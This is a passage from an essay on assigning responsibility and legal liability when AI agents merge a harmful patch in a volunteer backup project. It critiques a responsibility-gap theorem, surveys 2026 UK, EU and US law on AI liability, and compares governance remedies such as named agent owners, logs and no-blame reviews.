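For one maintainer and two agents, the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.667. If the autonomy is 0.75, each can have a share of at most 0.25. Together they account for at most 0.75, so at least a quarter of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that such a group has to make its agents less autonomous, give up the premises about cause and foresight, or accept that responsibility is incomplete. They add that logs and oversight boards can't solve the problem unless they also reduce the agents' autonomy.

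### Why the theorem doesn't hold up

The arithmetic is correct, but the limit on foresight doesn't follow from the argument for it. The proof sketch limits how much information a member has about the outcome, then treats this as a limit on the probability the member can assign to the outcome, which is a different quantity. Suppose the merging agent applies 95% of patches, for reasons completely opaque to Wen. Wen has no information about any particular patch but can still predict a merge with probability 0.95. With an autonomy of 0.75, the theorem would cap Wen's foresight at 0.25.

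The paper's own appendix contains the missing term. Its proof for two members limits foresight $\kappa$ to

$$\kappa \leq P(o) + \sqrt{I/2},$$

where $P(o)$ is how often the outcome happens anyway and $I$ is the member's information about it. For an outcome that happens 95% of the time, this gives 0.95 even if $I$ is zero. The full proof for a loop drops $P(o)$. It treats the hidden part of an agent's behaviour as something that others never predict correctly, though a person who guesses between "merge" and "don't merge" by tossing a coin is right half the time. With $P(o)$ put back, the contradiction disappears for common outcomes. Three members who can each foresee a merge with a probability of 0.95 have no trouble dividing up the responsibility for it.

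Rare outcomes still lead to a contradiction, even without agents or loops. Suppose Ruta, working alone, runs a command knowing that it has a 1% chance of wiping users' backups, and it wipes them. Premise 2 limits Ruta's share to 0.01, and premise 1 rules out everybody else, so 99% of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Most people would hold Ruta fully responsible. Premise 2 bases the limit on how likely the harm was, but responsibility depends on how well the person understood the risk. The same example undermines the claim that an acceptable division always exists below the threshold, because the proof assumes that the members' probabilities add up to at least one.

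The formula also has an odd consequence for larger groups. The table uses an autonomy of 0.75 throughout.

| Members in the loop | Threshold | Most responsibility they can hold together | Left over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1 | None |
| 10 | 0.9 | 2.5 | None |

Joel could apparently close the responsibility gap by adding another equally autonomous agent to the loop. This reverses the problem of many hands, because each extra participant is supposed to make responsibility easier to assign.

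Another difficulty is that agents receive shares too. If a loop of one maintainer and two agents has an autonomy of 0.6, it counts as governable because it is below the threshold. But the maintainer's share can't exceed 0.4, so at least 0.6 goes to the two agents between them, and they can't pay compensation or face any consequence that matters to them.

The theorem doesn't cover the bad merge, because no maintainer responded between the rating and the merge, so the decision ran in one direction. Tibebu and Shemtaga think such chains can be governed however autonomous the agents are, but there would still be nobody to answer the co-op's email.

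Tibebu and Shemtaga also simulated 3,000 random groups and found no exception to the threshold. An exception was impossible, because the same inequality makes the leftover share positive exactly when autonomy is above the threshold. They acknowledge that the simulations test only the model's internal consistency. Their examples from a hospital (autonomy 0.175) and a trading firm (0.621) also use invented figures, so neither the simulations nor the examples are evidence about real groups.

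The conflict behind the theorem is between the intuition that people should answer only for what they could foresee and the intuition that somebody should answer for every harm. Liability law often gives up the first. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for an employee's negligence. Under joint liability, an injured person can recover the whole loss from any one of several people who caused it, and those people sort out their shares afterwards. None of these rules limits what someone owes by how probable they thought the harm was.

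### Liability for agents at the end of 2026

England and Wales have the most detailed recent guidance. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed body, published a legal statement on unintended AI harms, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. It isn't binding, but courts are likely to consider it. Its main conclusion, according to the law firm Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), is that existing law can generally deal with these harms. An AI system has no legal personality, so liability has to fall on a person or an organisation.

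According to the statement, it is "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm an AI system causes by acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, notes that the system's autonomy bears on whether its developer is liable. In the theorem, more autonomy leaves more responsibility unassigned, whereas under this guidance it can strengthen the case against whoever built or deployed the system. The foreseeability test is also much easier to meet because it concerns the kind of act. The maintainers of a backup program could easily foresee that a deletion fault might get past an automatic check.

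An owner isn't vicariously liable for an agent as an employer is for an employee. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that vicarious liability requires another legal person who is liable in the first place, though an employer can be liable for an employee who misuses an AI tool. Some duties are stricter because the holder can't pass them on. A hospital has such a duty to treat its patients safely, so it would probably be liable for harm from an AI system even if it wasn't careless in using it. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) describe how an NHS trust could answer to the patient, who wouldn't have to work out who did what, and then seek a contribution from the developer.

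The statement also answers one form of the problem of many hands. Normally a claimant must show that the harm wouldn't have happened without the defendant's mistake. Suppose five members of a larger project had each carelessly raised the limit by ten lines, taking it from ten to sixty. A thirty-eight-line patch would still have got through if any one of them had left the limit alone, so each could say their increase made no difference. Where several people each breached a duty and contributed to a single harm, English courts can accept proof of a "material contribution" instead, and the statement says there is no reason in principle why this shouldn't apply to AI.

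The co-op would still have a difficult case against three volunteers. It would first have to show that they owed a duty of care to someone who downloaded a free program, probably under a licence that disclaims liability. A court could also reduce any damages if the co-op had been careless, for example by keeping no other copy of its accounts. If nobody was at fault and no stricter rule applies, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", in the statement's words, and the co-op bears the loss.

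The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) introduces strict liability for defective software, including AI systems. According to Product Law Perspective (2026), it applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Reed Smith points out that companies can't exclude this liability by contract. Heise's *EU directive* adds that manufacturers must name a business in the EU from which injured people can claim.

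Little of this helps the housing co-op. Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* (2025) says that the directive exempts free and open-source software developed and supplied outside commercial activity. Ruta, Joel and Wen would be exempt as long as they don't turn the program into a business. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* says that AI providers count as manufacturers, so the company behind the reviewing agent's model has less protection. But someone would have to show that a model is defective because it missed a fault in a patch. The EU has withdrawn a separate proposal for a directive on AI liability.

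*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the facts for themselves. The ruling suggests that warning users isn't always enough to avoid liability. However, it concerned a company's published statements, so it offers little guidance on cases involving volunteers and patches.

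American law is less settled. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that the White House preferred lawsuits to new rules, although legal experts doubted that existing law was adequate. The main hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts alone. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law." A bill by Senators Hawley and Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. A draft by Representative Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

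Mistakes that involve no crime raise similar questions. In discussing S. 5051, a Senate bill on consumer agents, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asks who is liable if an agent misreads a request to "book a good hotel" and reserves one that costs far more than the user expected. In December, Rossini (2026) still saw essential gaps in liability, especially for the companies that develop models, in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*

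### Five remedies for a small group

A small group can't wait for legislators to fill these gaps, and most volunteer projects can't afford a court case, but the group can arrange some remedies itself. The table compares five remedies for both the maintainers and the co-op, since an arrangement that protects the maintainers may do nothing for the co-op.

| Remedy | For the maintainers | For outsiders who are harmed |
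| --- | --- | --- |
| A named owner for each agent | Someone has the job of watching it, but may take the blame for other people's choices | A person to contact who can stop the agent |
| Shared liability agreed beforehand | No member has to bear the whole cost | A better chance of payment, if the members have money or insurance |
| Responsibility attached to roles | Duties survive holidays and resignations | A contact that stays the same when members change |
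| Logs | They can trace the cause, and show whether they took care | Evidence for a claim, if they can get access to it |
| A no-blame review | Members can admit mistakes, so the group can fix the cause | An explanation and a safer program, but no money |

Naming an owner is the simplest remedy for the problem of many hands. To avoid becoming a crumple zone, the owner needs to be able to read the agent's records, stop the agent and object to changes in its settings. The backup project's policy lets any maintainer stop an agent, but two of the three can loosen a limit against the third's wishes. If they overrule the owner, the owner should be able to hand the job to one of them before the change takes effect. The owner has to be a person. Calling the agent an "employee" doesn't make it answerable, and managers whose firms list agents on their organization charts took less responsibility themselves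 when they saw that label.

Giving each agent an owner isn't quite enough, because every agent can work as intended while the overall outcome is wrong. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) gives an example from lending. Two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but one has thinner credit records. Every agent gives cautious scores to people it knows little about and treats equal scores equally, so it passes its own check. The group with thinner records still gets fewer loans, and no agent's owner can explain the overall result. The paper proposes a system of owners and audit records for banks, but nobody has yet tested it in practice.

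In the bad merge, too, the reviewing agent applied its three conditions and the merging agent applied its twelve-hour rule. The backup project therefore also needs one person who answers for the whole process from patch to release.

The duty to answer messages about harm is better attached to a role than to a particular person. The maintainers could take monthly turns as release manager, with each handover in writing. The current release manager answers these messages, even if the fault dates from somebody else's turn. The rota also needs a deputy, because if Wen goes travelling while she is release manager, the co-op's email will go unanswered for as long as it would have without the role.

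An agreement on shared liability determines how the group's members split what they owe. Suppose rebuilding the co-op's accounts costs €3,000, a court holds all three maintainers jointly liable, and the co-op collects the whole sum from Joel. If the three had agreed on equal shares, Joel could recover €1,000 from each of the others. The agreement wouldn't bind the co-op, which could still claim from any of them, or the contributor, who never signed it. It also wouldn't provide money to pay a claim, so three people without savings would probably protect both themselves and their users better by joining an organisation that carries insurance.

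Shares, like the rule for changing the policy, are easier to agree on before anything goes wrong. Now that Joel knows he raised the limit, he has a reason to prefer equal shares, and Ruta and Wen have a reason to resist them.

Logs support the other remedies but can't replace them. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* predicts that disputes under English law will depend on proof of what caused the harm, which makes records and human oversight practical safeguards. But a log can count against the maintainers. A log showing that Joel quadrupled the limit without telling anyone would help the co-op more than it would help Joel, so outsiders have good reason to want one.

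In a no-blame review, the people involved describe what they did and knew, on the understanding that nobody will punish them for an honest mistake. Airlines and software companies have used such reviews for years. They suit the backup project because the useful facts are embarrassing. Wen has to admit knowing about a user with an idle machine, and Ruta has to admit assuming that Joel would look. If either expects blame, the group may never learn that it had all the knowledge it needed.

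The maintainers should send their findings to the co-op and let the treasurer ask questions, because a review that stays inside the group doesn't make them accountable to anyone outside it. A "no blame" review can still lead to changes for individuals. Joel can lose the right to edit the settings alone without the others treating him as a culprit. Writing down admissions carries some legal risk, so a group that faces a large claim should get advice before it publishes them.

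No experiment seems to have compared these remedies in groups that work with agents, so the choice depends mostly on how much time and money each one takes. An owner, a rota and a review take three volunteers a few hours, and the log is already part of their policy. Shared liability takes more thought and perhaps a lawyer, so it is worthwhile mainly for groups whose mistakes can cause outsiders large losses.

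The co-op shouldn't have to wait for any of this. One maintainer should reply this week on behalf of all three, probably Wen, who has dealt with a similar user before. The reply should explain that a patch changed which backups the program deletes, that the tests covered only machines in daily use, and that the maintainers had chosen to accept such patches without reading them. It should offer to help recover what is left on the dead disk, and be honest about whether the project can pay for anything. It should also say that the volunteer who started the program did nothing wrong.
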